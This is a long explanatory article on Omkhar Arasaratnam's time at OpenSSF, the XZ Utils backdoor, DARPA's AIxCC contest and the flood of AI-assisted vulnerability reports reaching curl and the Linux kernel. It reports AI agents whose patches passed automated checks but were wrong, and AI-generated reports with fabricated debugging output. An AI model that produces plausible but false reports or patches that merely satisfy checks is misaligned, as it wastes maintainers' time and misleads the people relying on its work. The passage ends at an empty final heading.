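# Omkhar Arasaratnam on AI vulnerability discovery and the burden on open-source maintainers

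## Who is Omkhar Arasaratnam, and who handles security reports in open source?

Omkhar Arasaratnam is a software security engineer who ran the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-funded body within the Linux Foundation, from May 2023 to September 2024. OpenSSF works on the security of open-source software, meaning programs whose source code anyone may read, use, change and share. While he ran it, OpenSSF advised the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a US government contest between AI systems that find and fix security flaws. Since he left, people working on open-source projects have had to read a growing number of reports about such flaws from users of AI tools.

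The person who handles a security report is usually a maintainer, who answers a project's bug reports and decides which changes to accept. Anyone can propose a change to open-source code. Some maintainers do this work as part of a paid job, but a great many are volunteers, and their software ends up in commercial products whose makers they have never met. In his farewell interview, an episode of OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), Arasaratnam cited an estimate by the software company Sonatype that 90% of commercial software contains open source. He thought the figure was probably too low.

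### From IBM to OpenSSF

Arasaratnam began his career in technical support at IBM. The company wanted Linux, the open-source operating system, to run well on its PowerPC processors, and in the late 1990s he had spare time and started tinkering with it. He became a maintainer for Gentoo, one of many packaged versions of Linux, and looked after its edition for 64-bit PowerPC machines. He told OpenSSF that this was part of his duties at IBM. He therefore had firsthand experience as a maintainer, but in a paid job, while most of his later remarks concern unpaid maintainers.

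He also contributed to the Linux kernel, the core of the system, and then spent about twenty years in security, leading teams at IBM, TD Bank Group, Deutsche Bank, Credit Suisse, JPMorgan Chase and Google. In a Linux Foundation interview soon after he joined OpenSSF on 1 May 2023, he said there is never enough time or money to fix everything in security. He constantly worried that he would put off the one fix that could prevent the next Log4Shell (a 2021 flaw in a Java logging library that left a vast number of servers open to attack). After OpenSSF, he returned from management to engineering. By April 2025 he was LinkedIn's first Distinguished Engineer for Information Security, according to ELC (2025), a network of engineering leaders that hosted him at an event in New York.

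OpenSSF publishes guides, builds tools, runs working groups and gives out money. Arasaratnam described one of the tools, Scorecard, in SiliconANGLE's *Enhancing open-source security* (2024) as a report card for the open-source components a project depends on. It checks each component's code repository for known good practices, such as two-factor authentication, and produces a score. Companies pay for much of the foundation's work. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam noted in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering Takeovers* (2024) that Microsoft, Google and Amazon fund OpenSSF's associated project Alpha-Omega, which pays for security work in critical open-source projects.

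### XZ Utils

A near-disaster in the spring of 2024 prompted that alert and some of Arasaratnam's plainest remarks about volunteers. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools that comes with nearly every version of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it alone, unpaid, in his spare time, according to CyberScoop's *Supply chain attack sends shockwaves through open-source community*. From October 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him fixes. Other accounts, apparently working with Tan, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to share the job. Collin, who had written on a public mailing list about long-term mental health problems, eventually made Tan a maintainer. In early 2024 Tan added a backdoor that could have given attackers access to millions of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, caught it in March because a system he was testing used too much processor time.

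Arasaratnam told CyberScoop that the XZ Utils backdoor was a people problem, which made it worse, because someone had tricked a human rather than broken a computer. He did not think there would be a "silver bullet". In TechCentral.ie's *Motivations behind XZ Utils backdoor may extend beyond rogue maintainer* (2024), he pointed to the small, unremarkable changes Tan had made along the way to see whether people were watching. In Reuters' *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024), he called it "incredibly intimidating" for volunteers to learn that well-resourced spies were now targeting them.

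The alert he wrote with Robin Bender Ginn, who heads the OpenJS Foundation (home to many widely used JavaScript projects), shows how closely this sort of attack resembles ordinary security reporting. OpenJS had received several similar emails under different names, urging it to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use to do harm). The emails gave no details, and the senders wanted to be made maintainers. OpenJS gave them no access. An alarming report without details can be the first step in an attack, exploiting the same sense of duty that leads maintainers to answer honest reports.

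Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam concluded that the main deterrent is good support for maintainers, many of whom work alone or in small teams and are overwhelmed by companies that depend on them and give little back. XZ is slightly awkward evidence for this, because Collin did get help, but it came from Tan, the attacker.

### What happens when a report arrives

The convention for reporting a vulnerability is coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells the project privately, by email or through a form on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, and publishes only after an agreed time or a fix. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* and GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* give maintainers much the same instructions.

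The maintainer first acknowledges the report, which takes a minute and ideally happens within a day or two. Triage can take far longer, because the maintainer has to decide whether the report is real, how serious it is and what to do about it first. They need to find out which steps produced the fault and which versions it affects, reproduce it, and check whether it lets someone read, alter or block something they shouldn't. Many reports don't meet that last condition. The behaviour may be intentional or an ordinary bug, or the finder may only be suggesting a way to harden the code, which OpenSSF does not count as a vulnerability report.

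Vague reports take the most time to handle. OpenSSF suggests asking the finder which lines of code are involved, what an attacker could ultimately do, and whether there is a working proof of concept (an input or short program that triggers the flaw). If the maintainer can't reproduce the problem and the finder has stopped replying despite several attempts at contact, the maintainer can close the report with a polite final note. For a suspected false alarm, GitHub recommends re-reading the details, asking for more, getting a second opinion and then writing down the reasons for the rejection. A wrong report can therefore take as long to triage as a correct one, and perhaps longer, since it is usually harder to confirm that something can't happen than to observe it happening.

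If the flaw is real, the maintainer and the finder agree on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes. On the mailing list for Linux distributors, embargoes should preferably last less than seven days and can last fourteen at most. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, and Google uses a 90-day deadline. OpenSSF treats all of these periods as starting points for negotiation, and says most finders will give extra time to a project that keeps talking to them. That is some comfort to a volunteer, although keeping up the conversation is also work.

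Then somebody has to write the patch, the change that removes the flaw. They have to do it in private, because a public fix more or less reveals the flaw to attackers before users can install it. Secrecy slows the work, and it raises the risk of an incomplete fix because few people can review the change. OpenSSF notes that when it wrote its guide, GitHub's private workspaces lacked access to a project's usual automated tests, so maintainers had to run them on their own machines. Maintainers also have to work out which past versions the flaw affects and avoid breaking the software of everyone who updates.

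The remaining steps are more administrative. The maintainer requests a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue that companies and scanning tools follow, and drafts an advisory telling users what to do. If large service providers rely on the project, the maintainer may warn them in advance, though OpenSSF thinks most projects don't need to. The maintainer then releases the fix and discloses the flaw at the same time, preferably early in the week and away from holidays. Withholding the details after that delays attackers by a few days at most, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

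OpenSSF recommends that a larger project give all this work to a team of three to seven people. In a project with one to five maintainers, the maintainers are the team. Neither guide includes measured hours for any step, so the exact split of the work is a matter of judgement. The team has to acknowledge and triage every report, but only the real ones also need a patch, a CVE request and a release, so a flood of real reports creates more work than an equal number of bad ones.

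The help a maintainer gets with a fix depends partly on who sent the report. Someone who uses the software has a reason to help test the fix, while an outside researcher may prefer to report the finding and move on, which OpenSSF considers normal. Even when the finder supplies a patch, OpenSSF tells maintainers to check its security, whoever wrote it, and that advice is hard to dispute after the XZ backdoor.

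### Paying for it

Arasaratnam's case for putting more money into open source relies on two numbers from a Harvard Business School study co-written by Frank Nagle. In his farewell interview with OpenSSF, he said that just over $4 billion goes into building and sustaining open source, and about $8.8 trillion in value comes out. He cites both numbers correctly but misdescribes the $4 billion figure.

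*Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (Whitacre, 2024) reproduced Nagle's own summary. The smaller figure, $4.15 billion, is the one-time cost of rewriting the most widely used packages if they were all deleted, not annual spending. The Stack reported that the researchers counted the lines of code in each package and used a standard model, COCOMO II, to convert the count into hours of labour. The $8.8 trillion is what companies would spend if open source did not exist and each had to write its own copy of every package it uses.

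The second figure comes from the first. According to Whitacre, the researchers multiplied each package's rewriting cost by the estimated number of companies using it. Dividing $8.8 trillion by $4.15 billion gives about 2,100, which on that method is roughly the number of companies sharing a typical package, with expensive packages counting for more. This ratio reflects how widely firms share code. It isn't a return on investment, which is how Arasaratnam used it, and it doesn't show what anyone pays maintainers today.

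Whitacre, a developer who then worked for the software company Sentry, rejects the $8.8 trillion figure. If open source vanished, he argues, a few companies would write the missing software and sell it to the rest, rather than each company writing its own. The researchers tried this version in an appendix and got $177 million, a tiny fraction of the $3.4 trillion they estimate companies spent on software in 2020. That looks too low to settle the matter, since it apparently wouldn't cover the $4.15 billion it costs a seller to write the code. Still, the estimate is a poor basis for a budget because it can range from millions to trillions depending on who rewrites the software.

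Even the researchers' preferred approach gives a wide range, from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026) in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*. The researchers think they underestimated because their data leave out operating systems. The Linux Foundation, OpenSSF's parent, sponsored the study.

The call for more money still stands, because it never really depended on the ratio. More useful evidence comes from a Linux Foundation survey of November 2025, with 567 responses. As Wladawsky-Berger reports it, 72% of the organisations contribute to open source in some way, 47% send in bug fixes, and 32% sponsor events or join foundations. (Firms that care about open source are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares are probably lower.) The average organisation also keeps 86 private, modified copies of open-source components,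 and each takes about 60 hours of labour per release cycle. That is more than 5,000 hours per cycle, or over two working years for one person, spent on versions that nobody outside the company can use. Companies evidently have labour to spend on open-source code, but much of that work never gets back to the people who maintain the original.

In the OpenSSF interview, Arasaratnam told both companies and governments, "Y'all need to step up." He admired Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which puts public money into open-source infrastructure, and wanted an American one, though he called that a lofty goal two months before a presidential election. The public-facing work he was proudest of was a program that makes quarterly grants to OpenSSF's technical projects. Those grants go to the foundation's own initiatives, so a lone volunteer like Collin would not have received the money directly.

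He explained the grants by saying that open source is too large to secure through work whose benefits grow only in proportion to the effort. The foundation therefore had to look for what he called "asymmetric opportunities", where the benefit grows faster than the work put in. That interview does not mention AI, though AI tools that find flaws would seem an obvious candidate. In 2023 he had told the Linux Foundation that the best way to deal with security problems is to prevent them, by building languages and frameworks in which the insecure choice is very hard to make.

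Arasaratnam told OpenSSF that money and engineering would not solve every problem, though clearing away the financial and technical ones would make the "gnarlier" ones easier. He worried about communities, companies and governments retreating into fiefdoms that an attacker could move between, and about the hazing that puts newcomers off. His longest example was the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, early drafts of which raised fears that maintainers could be liable for defects in their software. He recalled that when someone asked European Commission officials why they had not consulted the open-source world, they answered that they had asked and nobody turned up.

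## What did he expect of AI, and did the contest he backed bear it out?

Arasaratnam made few claims about AI that anyone could later check. His remarks come from a press announcement, a panel, two podcasts he hosted and one interview, and other people made the most specific forecasts in those sources.

In August 2023 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, launched AIxCC, and Arasaratnam gave a statement for the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023). He said it was in everyone's interest to find new ways to make the open-source supply chain "secure by construction", and he looked forward to the contest making it more secure. That phrase normally describes software built so that a type of flaw can't get in, an approach he recommended elsewhere that year. It is an odd fit for AIxCC, which was a contest for systems that find and repair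 flaws in existing code. OpenSSF later hired two specialists, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, to support the contest.

Two days after the announcement, he sat on a panel at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, with people from Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. DEF CON's *DARPA Announces an AI Cyber Initiative, Live at DC 32 and DC 33* lists a twenty-minute slot for the six panellists, so each had little time to speak. The panel is relevant here mainly because he made a remark there that he repeated a year later.

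### Host and guests

In the spring of 2024 Arasaratnam interviewed one of those panellists, Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, for OpenSSF's podcast and asked him how AI could make open source more secure. Knight said AI could help security teams where they lack skill, speed or scale, but the tools were very imperfect on their own. He also thought that language models had so far done poorly at static analysis (examining source code without running it), and that winning AIxCC would take more than clever prompts. Arasaratnam added only that he looked forward to seeing what the competitors came up with.

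He said more about his own views in OpenSSF's *Mark Russinovich and AI's Impact on Software Engineering*, a conversation with the chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure. Arasaratnam worried about people using models to learn unfamiliar subjects, because models can hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact. His example was a Canadian airline whose chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement travel. Russinovich predicted that AI would greatly help open source within a few years, through code review, smarter testing and written explanations of undocumented code.

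Arasaratnam argued that AI explanations of code are useful as documentation even when they are slightly wrong, because a reader who knows the programming language can spot the mistake, and the AI probably makes errors less often than someone working through all the code by hand. That is plausible for a comment beside the line it describes. It applies poorly to a vulnerability report, which may concern how several distant parts of a program interact, so knowing the language isn't enough to tell whether the report is right.

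His fullest remarks are in Security Boulevard's *Talking DSPM*, an interview recorded at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024 and mostly about corporate data. He thought AI's potential could be great, but "AI is not going to solve everything", and people were starting to learn where it was applicable. He doubted the point of giving math problems to large language models (LLMs, AI models trained on text and code) when computers already had good ways of solving them. He also plainly agreed with a co-presenter at DEF CON, "I think it was" Knight, who he recalled saying that the most ridiculous hallucination anyone had seen so far was the worst case, and that "It's only going to get better."

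When the interviewer asked what he was looking forward to that week, he named AIxCC. He described DARPA's thesis as being that traditional tools weren't doing a great job of static analysis on open source, so LLMs were worth trying. He expected OpenSSF to become steward of the winning systems in August 2025. He gave no figures, but the contest began producing some a few days later.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

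AIxCC's entrants built cyber reasoning systems, which find vulnerabilities, prove them and write patches without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code and records of all seven finalists. They had unusually good access, partly because they include contest organisers and Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team. Their praise of that team therefore deserves slightly less weight.

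A system starts with a project's source code and some harnesses, which are small programs that each feed input to one part of the software, such as the code that opens a PDF. The system then fuzzes the software by running the harnesses on large numbers of generated inputs to try to make the software fail. Checks added to the program, called sanitizers, stop it when it does something like read memory it shouldn't. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and generates variations of it.

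Fuzzing gets stuck when the input has to follow strict rules. Random changes to a compressed file usually corrupt it, so the program rejects it before reaching the code worth testing. An LLM can work out the required format from the source code and write a short Python script that produces valid inputs. In most of the systems, LLMs and static-analysis tools also pick out suspicious places in the code and discard those unlikely to be real flaws. An LLM agent then tries to write an input that reaches one of these places and triggers the flaw. Its failed attempts go back to the fuzzer, which may need to change them only slightly to succeed.

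An input that triggers a flaw is a proof of concept (the contest called it a "proof of vulnerability"). The system compares the resulting crash with earlier ones to avoid reporting the same flaw twice, then passes it to a patching agent. The agent looks for the underlying cause and writes a candidate patch. The system then rebuilds the software, reruns the input and usually runs the project's own tests. If any step fails, the error goes back to the agent for another try. On the podcast, Russinovich had recommended much the same checks for AI-written code.

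### What earned points

The scoring favoured repairs. Zhang and colleagues report that a patch earned up to 6 points, a proof of concept up to 2, and a correct verdict on a static-analysis warning up to 1. Teams could also bundle submissions about the same flaw, which earned up to 7 points or lost as many if any link was wrong. The value of patches, proofs and verdicts fell steadily to half by the deadline. A bug bounty, by contrast, pays people for valid reports and leaves the repair to the project.

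The organisers then multiplied each challenge's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, while one with 50% lost about 6% of its score and one with 40% lost about 13%. The organisers wanted to discourage spam without punishing experiments. That seems reasonable for a contest, but a maintainer would set a far harsher penalty, because someone who receives ten reports and finds that five are wrong loses much more than 6% of the day.

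The penalty was mild, but it moved Theori from second place to third. Without it, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by about 227 points to 220 and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million.

### The semifinal and the final

In the August 2024 semifinal, DARPA (2024) ran nearly 40 systems on altered copies of five projects: Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. The systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. Andrew Carney, the contest's manager, later put the total number of planted flaws at 59, so the systems found 37% and patched 25%. They also found one real bug, in SQLite3. In a message to the Openwall (2024) mailing list, an OpenSSF employee linked to Team Atlanta's account of the bug.

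In *AIxCC Semifinals at DEF CON Showcase AI's Potential*, Jeff Diecks (2024), who managed OpenSSF's part in the contest, saw the 15 patches as a promising sign that tools could fix flaws "with minimal toil for maintainers". He was right that a report with a fix attached is more useful than one that only adds to the backlog. But the organisers had planted those flaws in copies of the software, so the result couldn't show how much work maintainers would have had.

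The final came in August 2025, eleven months after Arasaratnam left OpenSSF. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours, and the rules prohibited human interaction, as Trail of Bits (2025) noted. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43. DARPA calls this patching 68% of the flaws identified, but 68% is the share of all 63. The share of those found is 80%. (Early accounts use a total of 70, which DARPA corrected.)

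These results are pooled, but a maintainer would probably run only one system. NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* credits the runner-up's system with 28 flaws found and 19 patches. The rise from the semifinal is also hard to attribute to better systems alone, because the organisers changed the projects, the budgets and the rules. In 2024, for example, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had triggered itself.

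DARPA also reported 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and 11 patches for them. All the patches were for Java projects. An outside organisation helped verify and report the flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws and 12 patches. Most of the Java flaws on their list are stack overflows or exhausted memory, which crash a program but don't normally let an attacker take it over. The C flaws include memory errors in curl and Wireshark that could be more serious.

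### What $152 bought

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney presented about $152 as the contest's average cost per successful task. A task could be a proof of concept, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle, so one flaw could account for several successes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* wrongly gave the figure as the cost of finding and patching one vulnerability.

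Even on that definition, the figure of $152 per success is puzzling. Carney put total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues list only about 590 submissions, including incorrect ones, after removing duplicates. The average may include many duplicates, since Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw before it crashed.

Trail of Bits' spending gives a more useful estimate. The team spent about $39,600 on computing and models in the final and got 19 accurate patches, or roughly $2,100 each, including what it spent on flaws it failed to fix. That is still cheap for a working repair, although it excludes the cost of building the system and having someone review the patch.

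### What separated the teams

Team Atlanta won by nearly 80%, largely because its system kept running. The organisers released challenges in seven phases, and the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working after the third and fourth phases respectively. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission software severely damaged its patching score. Zhang and colleagues think a system that applied only basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. Knight's guess that clever prompts wouldn't be enough was a good one, though what the teams also needed was fairly ordinary engineering.

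The teams differed just as much in how often their patches were accurate, by Zhang and colleagues' figures:

| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 32% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75% |
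| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33% |

In total, the judges marked 99 of 202 patches as accurate. The 103 inaccurate ones may include some that worked, because the judges also marked a working patch as inaccurate if it repeated a fix they had already credited. Theori and Fuzzing Brain produced 89 of the 103, mostly in bursts on one or two challenges. This spread suggests that a project's experience would depend heavily on how strictly someone had set up the tool.

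A different test by Zhang and colleagues gives a cleaner measure of wrong patches. They gave two simpler AI agents a working proof of concept for each of the 63 flaws and had them try to fix it. One of them, Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code, produced patches that passed every automated check for 53 flaws, but two reviewers who read the patches accepted a fix for only 33. The other agent's patches passed the checks for 57 flaws, and the reviewers accepted a fix for 31.

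Some of the rejected patches capped the number of times a loop could run instead of fixing the reason it never ended. One stopped a crash in an image library but got the colours wrong at the edges. Another, in systemd, removed a line that freed memory and so created a leak. The contest's judging relied on tests and triggering inputs, which can miss such mistakes, so some of the 43 "patched" flaws may have had bad patches too. The two agents' model use cost $341 in total, while the human review took two person-weeks.

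### Planted flaws and ordinary projects

These results may not fully carry over to a project that no contest had prepared, because the planted flaws were easier to find than the headline suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no LLM, on the relevant harnesses for up to six hours. In three attempts it found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which is good evidence that the LLMs contributed something. In 15 of those 22 cases, however, the challenge was to check a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search.

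The projects were also well prepared. They included curl, systemd, Wireshark and XZ Utils, and all the final's challenges used OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing project started at Google that supplies build tools and harnesses. The organisers helped to add projects that weren't yet on OSS-Fuzz. Five further challenges without harnesses went unscored. A small library with one volunteer may well have no harness either, and writing one takes someone who knows the code. Each team could also spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models, whereas a volunteer may have only a laptop.

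Triage hardly featured in the contest. Organisers sent out 13 static-analysis warnings, 5 of them false, and asked the systems to judge which were valid. The best system, from 42-b3yond-6ug, got 10 right. Trail of Bits' system answered only one. Thirteen warnings are too few to show much about how well the systems handle triage, which takes up much of a maintainer's time.

The real flaws are the best evidence against these doubts. Nobody had planted them, several were in widely used projects that people had already fuzzed for years, and every team found at least one. They show that the results weren't just an artefact of the planting, though not how a system would cope without harnesses.

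### Since the final

Arasaratnam's expectation about stewardship more or less came true. The finalists agreed to publish their systems, and Diecks later announced that OpenSSF was taking on OSS-CRS, which came out of the contest and is a framework for building and running such systems. OpenSSF's *AIxCC Part 4* (2026) describes teams using their systems to find bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a printing system.

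General-purpose models have since found many more vulnerabilities. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source projects in a first round of research. By DARPA's count, the seven contest systems had found 18 real flaws between them. The two efforts had different targets and budgets, so the ratio means little.

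AI's ability to attack software has changed just as much. AIxCC required only an input that triggered a flaw, not a working attack. In August 2025, Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told Air & Space Forces Magazine that LLMs were much worse at writing exploits than patches. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Anthropic had described a model that could chain several vulnerabilities and defeat standard security controls.

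The forecast Arasaratnam borrowed has held up well for finding flaws. The evidence on patches is older, since the agents whose incorrect fixes passed the automated checks ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but someone still has to read the patches to find the rest.

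## Have AI-assisted reports overwhelmed maintainers?

Arasaratnam doesn't seem to have said anything publicly about the load that AI-written reports put on volunteers. He left OpenSSF just as the problem was starting. Daniel Stenberg founded and leads curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, he dates the decline in the reports curl received to the second half of 2024. The nearest evidence from Arasaratnam's time is OpenSSF's post on the AIxCC semifinal, where Diecks welcomed the patches and remarked that maintainers already had plenty to fill a backlog. Over the next two years, most of the reports maintainers received came without fixes.

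### False reports

In December 2024, Seth Larson's *Slop security reports for open source* gave an early warning about worthless security reports. Larson, who triages reports for open-source projects, had noticed a run of them, which he blamed on LLMs, faulty scanner results or reporters who hadn't thought critically. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quoted him explaining that the reports looked legitimate at first glance, so they took time to refute. He also thought the problem was hard to tackle, because it affected thousands of projects separately and the secrecy around security reports discouraged maintainers from sharing their experiences.

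Larson advised maintainers to put as little effort into answering a sloppy report as the sender had put into writing it. That works once a maintainer knows the report is bad, but finding that out takes most of the effort when the report looks plausible.

The best figures come from curl, which Stenberg estimates has about thirty billion installations. The project began its bug bounty in April 2019 and received 477 reports over the next five and a half years. About 15% were vulnerabilities, 19% were ordinary bugs and 65% were neither. Stenberg didn't mind the junk much at the time because the team could usually dismiss it within minutes, but he warned that a long, well-argued false report could take much more time.

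In 2025 the share of confirmed vulnerabilities fell below 5%, and the team started getting that sort of report. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 about a supposed flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function named in the report did not exist. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

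It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to AI. In July 2025 Stenberg put AI slop at about 20% of that year's reports and genuine vulnerabilities at about 5%, leaving about three quarters that were neither. He suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters too, but he also complained that people were simply sending worse reports. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, from the following February, Stenberg (2026) put slop at 30% to 70% of submissions but admitted the exact rate was hard to assess.

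curl ended the bounty in January 2026, after paying over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to make things up, and he suspected that money was a big reason why curl had it worse than others. The evidence for that is mixed. HackerOne, the company that hosted curl's programme, compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year, although they were offering money as well. At Stenberg's talk in February, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty said its reports had risen by 600%.

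curl then moved its reporting channel from HackerOne to GitHub and went back a month later, still without rewards, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026* counted only eight reports during the month on GitHub, one of them real. The bounty hunters may have lost interest, or they may just not have found the new reporting channel.

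### Real reports

The lull didn't last. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. He also wrote that slop had stopped being a problem since the return to HackerOne in March. Confirmed vulnerabilities were back to 15% or 16% of reports, even though almost every reporter now used AI.

The end of the bounty can't be the whole reason reports improved, because other projects' reports improved too. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, said in Sonatype's *Defending Open Source in the Age of AI* that the leading models became much more accurate around February 2026. In March, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a kernel developer and Linux Foundation fellow, said in SiliconANGLE's *AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers* (2026) that maintainers of core infrastructure projects were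 all getting AI-generated reports of real bugs. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon, in what he called an unscientific poll, friends from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and Python, confirmed the trend.

False reports persisted in some places. CNCF warned in April that non-experts could now produce convincing but invalid reports as easily as real ones. In May a GitHub security engineer said his team was getting large numbers of submissions that showed no real security impact, according to Help Net Security. In the same article, Shubham Shah, a well-known security researcher, said organisations were taking much longer to review legitimate reports. He said he could no longer see himself sending his best work to certain bounty programmes he had contributed to for a decade.

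The Linux kernel's security list first received more AI slop, then more correct reports. Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel maintainer, who said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That grew to about ten a week over the following year, an increase he attributed entirely to AI slop. Since the start of 2026, the list had been getting five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

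Tarreau also reported that different people were sending in the same bug every day, which he said had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. People were spending all their time forwarding reports or telling senders that the bug already had a fix. Many of the correct reports weren't urgent. That same month, Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation* that people should have filed most of these tool-assisted reports as regular bugs.

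### What a report costs

In Axios's *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Robinson gave rough figures for how many reports projects receive. A popular project used to get two or three a week and a less popular one about one a month, but some projects were now getting hundreds at once. He estimated that a maintainer spends two to eight hours on each report. He later told Sonatype that this time covers understanding the problem, working out how someone could exploit it and thinking about a patch. Many of the new reporters couldn't help with any of that, because they didn't know enough to answer follow-up questions.

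Dividing those hours by the share of reports that are real gives the time spent per real flaw. At a 15% valid rate, a maintainer goes through nearly seven reports to find one real flaw, which takes about 13 to 53 hours. At 5% it takes twenty reports, or 40 to 160 hours.

This assumes that false reports take as long as real ones. If the nineteen false reports took ten minutes each, like much of the junk curl used to get, the total would be about 5 to 11 hours. But for plausible slop, Robinson's range looks about right. In July 2025 Stenberg said each report took three or four members of curl's seven-person security team half an hour to three hours each, which is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report.

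The cost per flaw doesn't show whether a team can keep up, because that also depends on how many reports arrive. In May, Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, said curl was getting more than one a day, double the rate of 2025. Applying Robinson's hours to curl's approximate figures gives this:

| Period | Reports a week | Valid rate | Hours per real flaw | Hours a week | Real flaws a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
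| 2019–2024 | 1.4 | 15% | 13–53 | 3–11 | 0.2 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 5% | 40–160 | 7–28 | 0.2 |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15% | 13–53 | 14–56 | 1 |

Reports in spring 2026 were as likely to be real as in the early years, but there were five times as many, so they took five times as much time in total. Seven reports a week would have taken 14 to 56 hours even if all of them had been real. Some of Stenberg's colleagues may have only three hours a week for curl. The estimate fits at least one actual week, for which Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, recorded seven reports, one of them a real vulnerability.

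Besides triaging reports, the curl team fixes the bugs they reveal, including those that aren't vulnerabilities. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that these ordinary bugs made up about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in 2026, up from 19% in the bounty's first years. Counting vulnerabilities too, about 58% of reports now lead to a fix, compared with 35% before. At these rates, curl has gone from about two such fixes a month to four a week.

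The same calculation is less reliable for the kernel. At two hours each, five to ten reports a day would take 10 to 20 hours, but someone who recognises a duplicate can deal with it in much less than two hours.

### How curl coped

By late May, halfway through its release cycle, curl had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on reports. He wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates. He said the team could have ignored the reports, but they felt responsible for software they had helped put on so many devices.

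For all of July, curl accepted no vulnerability reports except from companies with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation. No new company bought a support contract to get around the pause, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. But a month may be too short for a large company to sign a contract. On other projects' security teams he belonged to, the flood of reports had barely slowed.

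The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and the team was soon short of time again. From 26 October it asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly and only more serious ones privately. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg admitted that each report would take as much work as before but hoped more people would share that work. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

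Curl and the kernel are famous projects with security teams, but most open-source projects have a single maintainer, according to Stenberg. Axios reported that slop was mainly hitting the most popular projects, so many small ones may have escaped so far. James Ranson, who maintains the smaller project Trickster, told Axios that people like him were praying they wouldn't be next. They could be overwhelmed by far fewer reports than curl gets, since one report a week that takes eight hours to handle could use up all of a volunteer's spare time.

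### Are the reports worth the trouble?

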